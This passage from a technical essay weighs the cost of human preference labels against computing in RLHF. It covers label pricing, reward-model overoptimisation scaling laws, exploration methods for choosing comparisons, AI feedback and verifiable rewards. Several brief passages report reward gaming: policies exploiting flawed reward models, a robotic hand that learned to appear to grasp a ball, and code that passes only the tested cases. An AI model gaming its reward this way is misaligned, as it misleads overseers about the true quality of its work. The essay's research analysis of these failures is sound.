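Earlier responses can also serve as drafts. SPEC-RL reuses the policy's response to the same prompt from the previous pass over the data, keeping the opening tokens that the current policy accepts and generating only the rest. This needs no draft model, but according to *BubbleSpec* (2026), old responses become less useful when a large dataset leaves many updates between passes. BubbleSpec instead prepares drafts for the next steps on processors that would otherwise wait for the longest responses to finish. Iso and colleagues found that drafting by simply matching repeated phrases made generation slower than using no drafts.

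*EfficientRollout* (2026) combines the two forms of compression by using a quantised copy of the current policy as the draft model. Each new policy supplies its own draft, so the draft is always up to date and needs no separate training. The full-precision policy checks every token, so rounding errors lower the acceptance rate but don't reach the training data. The second copy takes extra memory. For a policy of 7 billion weights, a 4-bit copy would add about 3.5 GB to the policy's own 14 GB.

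## What human feedback costs beside the computing

Faster generation and training do not change the cost of human labels, so a team's overall savings depend on how much it spends on computing relative to labels.

### What goes into the price of a label

A large part of a labeller's time goes on reading. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI project, reports how long people took to compare summaries of book passages of about 600 tokens. Reading a passage took 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries took another 1.5, or 4 minutes for a single comparison. Labellers usually made three comparisons per passage, which spread the reading time. If reading takes $R$ minutes, comparing takes $C$, and $k$ comparisons share one text, each label takes

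$$\frac{R}{k} + C$$

minutes, or about 2.3 here. The measured time was lower still, at 1.8 minutes.

However, labels that share a text carry less information than unrelated ones. Three summaries have only six possible rankings, so comparing every pair gives at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits, whereas three unrelated comparisons could give 3 bits. Comparing every pair still gives nearly twice as much information per minute as making single comparisons.

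Suppose a team needs 10,000 comparisons and each takes two minutes. One person would need 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. Splitting the work among fifty labellers cuts the time to under seven hours each but leaves the total wages unchanged, just as parallel computing saves time and not money. It also adds overhead, because every labeller needs training.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes this overhead for OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. The researchers paid labellers by the hour, including for an initial training period, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's tasks came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could check whether labellers agreed with one another. The researchers also answered labellers' questions in a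 chat room, held office hours and discussed disagreements on video calls.

The table adds some of these costs to the example, assuming a wage of 20 dollars per hour, five hours of training per labeller and 15% of questions from a shared pool.

| Work by 50 labellers | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 comparisons of two minutes each | 333 | $6,660 |
| Training | 250 | $5,000 |
| Shared questions | 59 | $1,180 |
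| Total with one judgement per comparison | 642 | $12,840 |
| Two more judgements per comparison | 667 | $13,340 |
| Total with three judgements per comparison | 1,309 | $26,180 |

These costs raise the price of a label from 67 cents, for the work alone, to 1.28 dollars. Training five labellers instead of 50 would cost only 500 dollars, but each would need almost two weeks to make the comparisons. The table leaves out the researchers' time, agency fees and the cost of training people who don't pass.

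Having several people label the same comparison makes the judgements more reliable. In the Reddit project, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three labellers agreed 77% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one judgement for most comparisons so that they could label more of them. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Labels that people had marked with low confidence were less useful than the others, but removing them made the reward model worse.

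*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives about 500,000 dollars as an example of a smaller contract with a data company, which typically delivers the labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Teams often have to discard more of the early batches, while they and the company are still working out the instructions. If a quarter of the labels are unusable, each usable one costs a third more. Teams may also have to book specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming weeks ahead, so they can't always get labels sooner by paying for more people.

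### Labels and computing in four projects

In the first of these projects, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game-playing programs and simulated robots, not language models. They showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. The average answer took three to five seconds. The researchers estimated that computing for a typical Atari game cost about $25, for one day on a rented machine with a single GPU. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

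Labels cost about 1.4 times as much as computing, even though people judged less than 1% of the program's behaviour. The reward model had already reduced the need for human judgements about a thousandfold. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing it further would bring diminishing returns, because computing would soon make up most of the cost.

Judging text takes much longer. The Reddit project used 64,832 comparisons, which Stiennon and colleagues say took "thousands of labeler hours". Before seeing the original post, labellers also wrote down how they understood each summary. Training the 6.7-billion-weight policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours.

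The paper gives no prices, so these costs are rough estimates. At 4 dollars per GPU-hour, about the rate used in DeepSpeed-Chat's prices, the computing would cost 31,000 dollars. At 20 dollars per hour, 2,000 hours of labelling would cost 40,000 dollars. Labelling would cost more than this training run unless wages were much lower. However, the estimate understates the total computing cost because it leaves out earlier experiments and the smaller models that used the same labels.

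OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and kept the team small to make close communication easier (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts. Ranking four responses gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so one reading of a prompt produced many labels. The comparisons for one prompt overlap so much that the reward model overfitted when the researchers treated them as separate examples, so they trained on each prompt's comparisons together.

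Reinforcement learning for the largest model, with 175 billion weights, took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for pretraining the original GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. Ouyang and colleagues add that data collection and all the training runs, including experiments, together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

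Whether labels or computing cost more is hard to tell from these figures. An A100 can perform up to $312 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. If it achieved 30% of that speed, the 60 petaflop/s-days would take

$$\frac{60 \times 10^{15} \times 24}{0.3 \times 312 \times 10^{12}} \approx 15{,}400 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

or about 62,000 dollars' worth at 4 dollars each. At 10% of top speed, which is plausible for a run that spends much of its time generating text, the bill would be 185,000 dollars. If ranking the responses to one prompt took ten minutes, the training labels would take about 5,500 hours and cost 111,000 dollars at 20 dollars per hour. Labels would then cost between 0.6 and 1.8 times as much as the final reinforcement learning run. The wage, the ranking time and the processor speeds are all assumptions.

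*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons, about 22 times as many as the Reddit project used. At two minutes per comparison and 20 dollars per hour, they would take about 47,000 hours and cost about 945,000 dollars. The true cost may well be higher, because annotators also wrote the prompts and the conversations averaged 3.9 turns.

Labelling was a recurring cost for Meta, which collected these comparisons in weekly batches. Before training each new version of the model, the team gathered labels on responses from the current one to keep the reward models accurate. The reward models were still improving with more labels when collection ended.

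### What DeepSpeed-Chat's prices leave out

Yao and colleagues advertise costs of 290 dollars for a model with 13 billion weights and 1,920 dollars for one with 66 billion, but these figures cover only the reinforcement learning step. For the larger model, supervised fine-tuning took another 82 minutes on the same 64 processors, and training the reward model took 5 minutes. At the same hourly rate, those two steps would add about 370 dollars.

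The larger omission is human labour. DeepSpeed-Chat's second step needs a dataset in which people have ranked several answers to each question, and the prices don't include the cost of making one. A team that can use a public dataset avoids this cost only because someone else has paid it. Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers contains about 166,000 comparisons, by Meta's count. Making that many at two minutes each would take 5,500 hours and cost 111,000 dollars at the assumed wage, or about 380 times the advertised price of the 13-billion-weight run.

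Public labels may also suit a new model less well than labels on its own responses. Lambert notes that many new teams avoid collecting human data by using a ready-made reward model or AI feedback. The advertised price is realistic for such a team, but it doesn't show what it costs to teach a model preferences that nobody has recorded yet.

### An estimate for leading models

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, tried to compare the costs of human data and computing across the industry. They added up the estimated 2024 revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

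The two totals don't measure the same activity. A labelling company's revenue may include work for other customers and for models that never appeared, whereas the computing total leaves out experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centres. Suppose only half the revenue came from work on these models, and experiments used twice as much computing as the final runs. The ratio would then be

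$$\frac{3.1 \times 0.5}{1 + 2} \approx 0.52,$$

and computing would cost about twice as much as labelling. There is also an error in the other direction, because the revenues leave out annotators whom AI companies employ directly.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the 88-fold growth largely to Mercor, whose annual revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. But Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor's growth was far too small to multiply the industry's total by 88. The 88-fold figure is a poor guide to how fast the total grew, and may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

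Their two case studies give much higher ratios. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, cost about $500,000 to train on about 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples. At the same price per example, its data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing.

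Both ratios depend on the assumed price of 100 dollars per example. Zhu and Kang point out that even if the true price were a tenth of that, data would still cost about 3 and 17 times as much as computing. But for MiniMax-M1, data would cost only as much as computing at 3.57 dollars per example. An expert could hardly write and check a difficult problem for that price, but a preference label could easily cost less. At the 1.28 dollars per label in the earlier example, 140,000 labels would cost about 179,000 dollars, roughly a third of the cost of computing.

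The price also applies only if people made the examples from scratch. Examples copied from an existing collection or produced by another model would cost much less. The data in the two case studies appear to be mainly problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the ratios of 28 and 167 are weak evidence about preference labels. The industry-wide figure covers all kinds of labelling, from preference labels to expert solutions, and the revenue estimates don't separate them.

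The ratio of 3.1 may have changed since 2024 and is best treated as one plausible value in a wide range. According to Bloomberg, as quoted by Zhu and Kang, Scale AI expected its sales to more than double to 2 billion dollars in 2025. But AI feedback can replace some human labels at a much lower price, and Lambert writes that the mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

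### What cheaper computing saves from the whole budget

Amdahl's law applies to money as well as time. Let $\rho$ be the cost of labels divided by the cost of computing. Computing then makes up $1/(1+\rho)$ of the total. If it becomes $s$ times as cheap, the team saves

$$\frac{1 - 1/s}{1 + \rho}$$

of its whole budget. At Zhu and Kang's ratio, for every dollar of computing a team also pays 3.10 dollars for labels. Computing that is ten times cheaper saves 90 cents of the 4.10 dollars, or 22%. Free computing would save 24%.

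Cheaper computing saves a much larger share of the total when computing is most of the cost. Suppose a team buys labels for 500,000 dollars and then uses 400,000 GPU-hours, about as much as Khatri and colleagues used to compare training methods. At 4 dollars per GPU-hour, the computing costs 1.6 million dollars. Cutting that to a tenth saves 1.44 million of the 2.1 million total, or 69%.

| Case | Labels per dollar of computing | Saving if computing costs half | Saving if it costs a tenth | Saving if it is free |
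|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 GPU-hours and a $500,000 label contract | $0.31 | 38% | 69% | 76% |
| Atari estimate by Christiano and colleagues | $1.44 | 20% | 37% | 41% |
| Industry estimate by Zhu and Kang | $3.10 | 12% | 22% | 24% |
| MiniMax-M1 at $100 per example | $28 | 2% | 3% | 3% |

Most measured savings are far smaller than tenfold. In the more reliable of the two comparisons on the chatbot, asynchronous training reduced GPU-hours by 28%. At a ratio of 3.1, the same reduction across all computing would lower the total bill by about 7%. A company that trains its own models from scratch would save a smaller share, because Zhu and Kang's computing total includes pretraining, which faster RLHF doesn't make cheaper. If RLHF accounted for a tenth of that computing, making it free would save only 2.4% of the total bill.

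Cheaper computing helps a team more if it reuses its labels. In the earlier example, 10,000 labels cost 12,840 dollars, about 44 times as much as DeepSpeed-Chat's 290-dollar training run for a 13-billion-weight model. After 44 such runs on the same labels, the team would have spent about as much on computing as on people. For researchers who test many algorithms on one public dataset, computing may be nearly the whole budget. A company that needs new labels for every version of its model has less to gain. If labels cost it 3.1 times as much as computing, halving the cost of labels would save 38% of the total, more than free computing would.

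## Why cheaper computing does not replace human labels, and what can

A team that pays more for labels than for computing gains most by needing fewer labels. The simplest way to use cheap processors for this is to train the policy for longer on existing labels, but that helps only until overoptimisation sets in, when the reward model's scores keep rising while people like the responses less.

### How longer training lowers the true reward

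Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where the decline begins. Asking people often enough would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-weight reward model as the true standard of quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, trained policies against the small models with PPO, and checked the policies with the gold model.

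They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

A higher $\alpha$ means a larger gain for each unit of distance, and a higher $\beta$ means that the gain wears off sooner. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

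$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*.$$

The whole gain is gone at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. With the invented values $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve runs as follows, where a gain of 1 is one standard deviation of the gold scores:

| Distance $d$ | Divergence $d^2$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 |
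| 4.5 (the peak) | 20 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.67 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −0.62 |

Without a penalty on drift, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A policy whose quality peaks after 1,000 steps is therefore back at its starting quality after about 2,700. If a team that had been stopping at the peak made training three times as fast and ran it for the same number of hours, it would end up with a worse model than the one it started from.

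In one of the paper's examples of such a decline, a small reward model chose the best of several answers to the question of what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers it chose a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 it chose an answer about a tornado. The small model scored this answer almost four times as high as the sponge, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. Scores for single questions fluctuate a good deal, and the smooth curve appears only in averages.

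Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the true reward falls behind the reward model's score. The first is random noise in the reward model, which leads a policy that seeks high scores to favour some responses that the model overrates by chance. If the noise varies as much as the true reward and both follow a normal distribution, the true reward still rises, but only half as fast as the score. Such noise therefore can't explain why the true reward declines, and they think the decline comes mainly from responses unlike any in the labelled data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data.

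Penalizing drift didn't solve the problem in their experiments. The penalty stopped the policy earlier but gave no more gold reward at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

### How the number of labels moves the peak

Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model on more labels substantially raised the gold reward after optimisation and reduced overoptimisation, while training longer on the same labels did neither. They trained reward models for one pass over 2,000 comparisons, four passes over the same 2,000, and one pass over 8,000. The last two runs took the same number of training steps. The loss on new comparisons was 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655 respectively, where guessing gives 0.693. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models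 of every size were barely better than guessing.

They found no simple rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of labels. With larger reward models, $\alpha$ stayed almost constant and $\beta$ fell. If extra labels have a similar effect, even a small drop in $\beta$ could raise the gain substantially. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.16 would move the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 8.4 and raise the gain from 0.90 to 1.34.

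DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's choices as the measure of true quality. The formula fits the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

The missing rule for labels is the subject of more recent work. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain $\Delta$ from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$:

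$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible responses, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels don't help to judge any others. The best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, a gap that grows very slowly with $n$.

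If $p$ is 1%, the limit with 10,000 labels is 3.26$\sigma$, and a divergence above 5.3 can't raise it. With 100,000 labels, the limit is 3.90$\sigma$, and a divergence above 7.6 can't raise it. Ten times as many labels therefore raise the limit by 20%, while more computing doesn't raise the limit once the policy has reached that divergence.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion weights supplied up to 300,000 labels, and smaller models learned from them. For the smallest, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the strongly diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels.

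Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training policies, so a team can't copy their limits on divergence directly into a PPO run. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, PPO used far more divergence than choosing the best of several responses did. Aouad and colleagues also didn't test human labels, and their proof assumes that someone picks the pairs before learning anything about which responses are good. A method that picks each new pair based on earlier answers may do better.

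### Why labels go out of date

New labels on the current policy's responses can repair some of the damage. Gao and colleagues calculate what happens if a team covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and fits a new reward model to fresh labels before each one:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

In the earlier example, moving a distance of 8 in one stage gave a gain of 0.67. The predicted gain for moving the same distance in two stages is 1.78. This prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. The prediction must fail at some point as the stages get shorter.

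Teams prefer labels on the current model's responses because every model has its own writing habits, but Lambert notes that the evidence for this is not well documented. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports one small comparison, using three rounds of labelling and training with a reward model as the labeller. The final win rate was 92.5% and the average reward 0.21 when both responses in each pair came from the current policy, compared with 91.7% and −2.63 when one came from the previous version and the other from the starting model.

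Pairs of responses from the current policy may be harder to judge and so more informative. A label on two evenly matched responses carries one bit of information. If a new model's response beats an old one's 95% of the time, the label carries only 0.29 bits.

Faster training therefore makes a team need labels sooner. Suppose each round takes seven days to collect 10,000 labels and four days to train. If training becomes four times as fast, a round takes eight days instead of eleven, so the project runs only 1.4 times as fast. The processors sit idle during labeling for 88% of each round, up from 64%. Over twelve weeks, the team would use about 105,000 labels instead of 76,000, which adds roughly $37,000 in labeling costs at the $1.28 per label estimated earlier.

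Slow training also wastes labels. Lambert describes teams whose training still doesn't work properly in the last weeks of a labelling contract, so they have to keep collecting judgements of responses from a model they don't trust.

### Disagreement that training cannot settle

Random mistakes average out over many labels, but the differences between annotators that Liu and colleagues describe remain. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, even a perfect reward model predicts a random person's choice only 70% of the time. Its average loss on that pair can't fall below

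$$-0.7 \log 0.7 - 0.3 \log 0.3 \approx 0.61,$$

and any training that pushes the loss lower on the recorded labels is only memorising who happened to answer.

The agreement rates in OpenAI's Reddit project suggest that labelling mistakes aren't purely random. Single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote of three labellers would have agreed 81% of the time, but the measured rate was 77%. The labellers may have shared some habits, or the researchers' own answers may have varied.

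Reinforcement learning also magnifies a majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one, and the starting model writes each half the time. A reward model fitted to their choices gives the short answer a lead of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With $\beta$ now standing for the penalty on drift, as in the DPO derivation, and set to 0.1, the best policy writes the short answer with odds of

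$$e^{0.41/0.1} \approx 58 \text{ to } 1,$$

or 98% of the time. More computing brings the policy closer to 98%. Whether the other 40% should get a different answer is a question about whose preferences count, and someone has to decide it.

Nearly all labellers share some biases. According to Lambert, a response's opening words, length, formatting and flattery can sway them too much. A reward model learns these biases along with labellers' other preferences. The experiments by Gao and colleagues leave out this gap between what people choose and what they really want, so overoptimisation with human labels could be worse than their curves show. They mention, for example, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

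### Spending computing to choose better comparisons

A team can also use computing before anyone labels anything, to find the comparisons worth asking about. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. The policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion weights that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Each round works as follows:

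1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. For every pair, the reward model estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first response. It makes 100 such estimates, using 100 small networks attached to one large language model. The networks start from different random weights, so their estimates differ most where earlier labels provide little guidance.
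3. For each prompt, the system selects the pair with the largest variance among the 100 estimates and asks for a label.
4. The reward model and the small networks learn from the 64 new choices.
5. The policy learns from the updated reward model, using these prompts and 64 new ones. The next round starts with the new policy.

The variance distinguishes two cases with the same average prediction. If all 100 networks put the probability at 50%, the variance is zero. Every network rates the responses as about equally good, so a label would be nearly random. If half the networks put it at 90% and half at 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the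 most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

Frequent updates of this sort had tended to fail, with performance collapsing after some number of batches. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant $\varepsilon$ to the training signal. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the signal is

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon,$$

so the policy learns slightly more from a good response than it unlearns from an equally bad one. They also held the policy close to a running average of its own recent weights.

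With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched the win rate that ordinary offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The offline version uses only labels on responses from the starting policy, so it is a weak baseline for a company that already collects fresh labels every week. Updating the policy during collection, without the 100 networks, also did much better than the offline version, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the gain. Earlier work on choosing comparisons reported savings of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

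A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices supplied all the labels in this experiment and also judged the finished policies. It sampled each label from its estimated probabilities, so the labels contained noise. But unlike human labellers, it applied one fixed set of preferences, without fatigue or delay. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be hard to learn, which makes the result more credible. Still, the experiment shows only a saving in simulated labels. They also leave out many of the details that others would need to repeat it.

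The abstract gives a much larger figure, a 1,000-fold saving. It comes from fitting the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. The curves predict that the new system with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. The offline runs stopped at 200,000, so the prediction extends their curve by a factor of 5,000. Taking the round figures for both points, each doubling of the new system's labels would have to be worth a 4.5-fold increase for the offline method. If it were worth a 3.5-fold increase, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold. The tenfold figure is a measurement, and the 1,000-fold figure depends on a trend that nobody has observed at that scale.

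The new system requires modest extra computing. According to the paper, it generates 32 responses per label, while the offline method generates four. For equal quality, the new system needs about 640,000 responses and 20,000 labels, compared with 800,000 responses and 200,000 labels for the offline method. The 100 networks add less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

### Rewarding unfamiliar comparisons

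Zhang and colleagues' method, data-dependent exploration for preference optimisation (DEPO), adds a bonus to the DPO objective instead of picking one pair out of many. The bonus encourages the policy to write responses unlike those in earlier comparisons.

DEPO represents each response by 512 numbers computed from a language model's internal state, and each comparison by the difference $\psi$ between two such lists. A matrix keeps a record of all the comparisons so far, and the bonus depends on how well they cover a new one:

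$$V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^{\top}, \qquad b = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}.$$

Here $\lambda > 0$ sets the starting value of the matrix, and $\gamma > 0$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose $\lambda = \gamma = 1$, there are two features, and 100 earlier comparisons all differed by one unit in the first feature only. Another comparison of the same kind gets a bonus of $\sqrt{1/101} \approx 0.1$, while a comparison that differs by one unit in the second feature only gets a bonus of 1.

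Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with online DPO and two earlier exploration methods, XPO and POPO, on a model with 8 billion weights. All four had three rounds of training. The percentages below are win rates:

| Method | Narrow domain | General questions | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 72.5% | 91.2% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 91.6% | 38.2% |
| POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% | 40.1% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% | 41.6% |

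DEPO leads the next best method by about one point, which is not much more than the reported uncertainty of around half a point. A reward model supplied the labels here too. DEPO got better results after the same number of rounds, which suggests that it could reach a given quality with fewer labels, but the comparison doesn't measure how many fewer.

An exploration bonus can also waste labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses an earlier method, VPO, in a case with one good response and two bad ones. VPO encourages responses whose reward is uncertain relative to a baseline, which in the simplest version is the good response. If the first round misses the good response, the rewards of the two bad ones relative to it remain uncertain, so the policy keeps generating them. People then compare the two bad responses,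 and their labels provide no information about the good one.

With a maximum reward of 1 and a drift penalty of 0.1, this can go on for about 11,000 rounds, and the chance of it happening is at least 16%. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous version. Their proofs cover a simplified problem with no prompts. The system from Asghari and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures uncertainty about the same pair that it sends to the labeller. However, it still can't request a label for a good response that the policy never writes.

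### Labels from a language model

AI feedback replaces the human labeller with a language model, which reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of the method, people write a list of principles, such as that answers should be truthful and should not encourage violence. The model uses one of these principles to choose between the responses, and its choices train a reward model just as human labels would. People only have to write the principles once, so they don't need to label thousands of responses.

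In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs 1 dollar or more, and sometimes above 10 dollars per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than 1 cent. These are rough figures from experience, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. At 1 dollar per human label and 1 cent per AI label, 200,000 labels would cost 200,000 dollars from people and 2,000 dollars from a model.

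Lambert reports that academic studies find AI labels about as good as human ones, especially on chat tasks. Leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. According to Lambert, AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased.

Extra labels remove only random errors. If each person judges a pair correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of nine people is right 90% of the time. But if a model wrongly prefers the longer of two answers, asking it nine times mostly repeats the same mistake. Language models also tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models. A team could buy a hundred times as many AI labels for the same money and delay overoptimisation as measured by the AI judge, without people seeing any improvement.

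Mixing human and AI labels may work better than using either alone. Lambert cites studies that send difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. If people judged 10% of the 200,000 pairs, labeling would cost about $21,800, 89% less than having people judge them all. Skywork-Reward-V2, the series of small reward models, relied on a similar division of work. Lambert recommends that new teams try AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human labels eventually.

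### Rewards from a program

A verifiable reward needs no judge of either kind. The program that checks answers can also produce preference pairs by marking a correct response as preferred to an incorrect one. In their programming experiment, Zhang and colleagues preferred whichever of two programs passed more tests, and settled ties by the number of errors. A 7-billion-weight coding model solved 3.8% of medium-difficulty problems before training, 14.5% after online DPO and 18.8% after DEPO.

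These rewards avoid several of the problems above. A correct answer stays correct whichever model attempts the question, so the data don't go out of date as the policy changes, and annotators have nothing to disagree about. More computing can therefore keep improving the policy for longer. People still have to write or check the problems. Zhu and Kang assumed a cost of $100 per example, which would buy 78 preference labels at $1.28 each, but a team can reuse each problem for every new model.

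The main limit is what a program can check. One of Lambert's examples asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the letters but not the quality of the poem, so a policy trained only on that check gets no extra reward for writing a better one. Mistakes in the answer key and gaps in the tests also make the reward wrong. For example, code that handles only the tested cases gets the full reward.

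Rubrics extend this approach to questions without a single correct answer. For each prompt, a person or a model writes a list of criteria, and a language model decides which of them a response meets. If the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the criteria include that the response lists exactly five objects, that each comes from a different culture and period, and that the style is clear. A model can check the number of objects almost as reliably as a program could, but its judgement of style has the same biases as any other AI feedback. Lambert reports that rubrics have improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, but writing one for every prompt adds to the cost.

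### When cheaper computing makes the exchange worthwhile

Using computing to save labels pays if

$$\text{extra GPU-hours} \times \text{price per GPU-hour} \;<\; \text{labels saved} \times \text{price per label}.$$

At 4 dollars per GPU-hour and 1.28 dollars per label, the money saved by skipping one label pays for about 19 minutes on one GPU. If parallel training or compression halves the cost of computing, the same saving pays for work that used to take 38 minutes.

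Software efficiency hardly matters for a method that saves a very large number of labels. If the tenfold saving measured by Asghari and colleagues held for real people, 180,000 fewer labels would save about 230,000 dollars, enough to buy 57,600 GPU-hours, so the method would save money even on quite inefficient software. For methods with small savings, efficiency determines whether they are worth using. A method that saves 1,000 labels but needs 500 extra GPU-hours spends 2,000 dollars on computing to save 1,280 dollars on labels. If the software ran twice as fast, the extra computing would cost 1,000 dollars and the method would be worth using.

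Faster generation helps most here, because choosing comparisons requires generating many responses that nobody will label. Speculative decoding is well suited to this, having roughly doubled generation speed in the RLHFSpec tests. LoRA helps less because it mainly speeds up the updates. With AI feedback and verifiable rewards, computing is most of the remaining cost, so cutting GPU-hours by a given percentage lowers that cost by almost the same percentage.

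Faster updates also reduce labelling costs when people label while the policy trains. Suppose 64 labellers each judge one comparison, taking two minutes, and then wait for the update. Collecting 20,000 labels takes about 312 such rounds, and the judging itself costs 13,300 dollars at 20 dollars per hour. If each update takes ten minutes, the labellers' waiting time costs another 66,600 dollars. If it takes one minute, the waiting costs 6,700 dollars. A team may therefore benefit from renting many more processors, even if this raises the computing bill. It could also have people judge responses from the previous version of the policy while the next one trains, which removes most of the waiting but means the labels come from a slightly older policy's responses.
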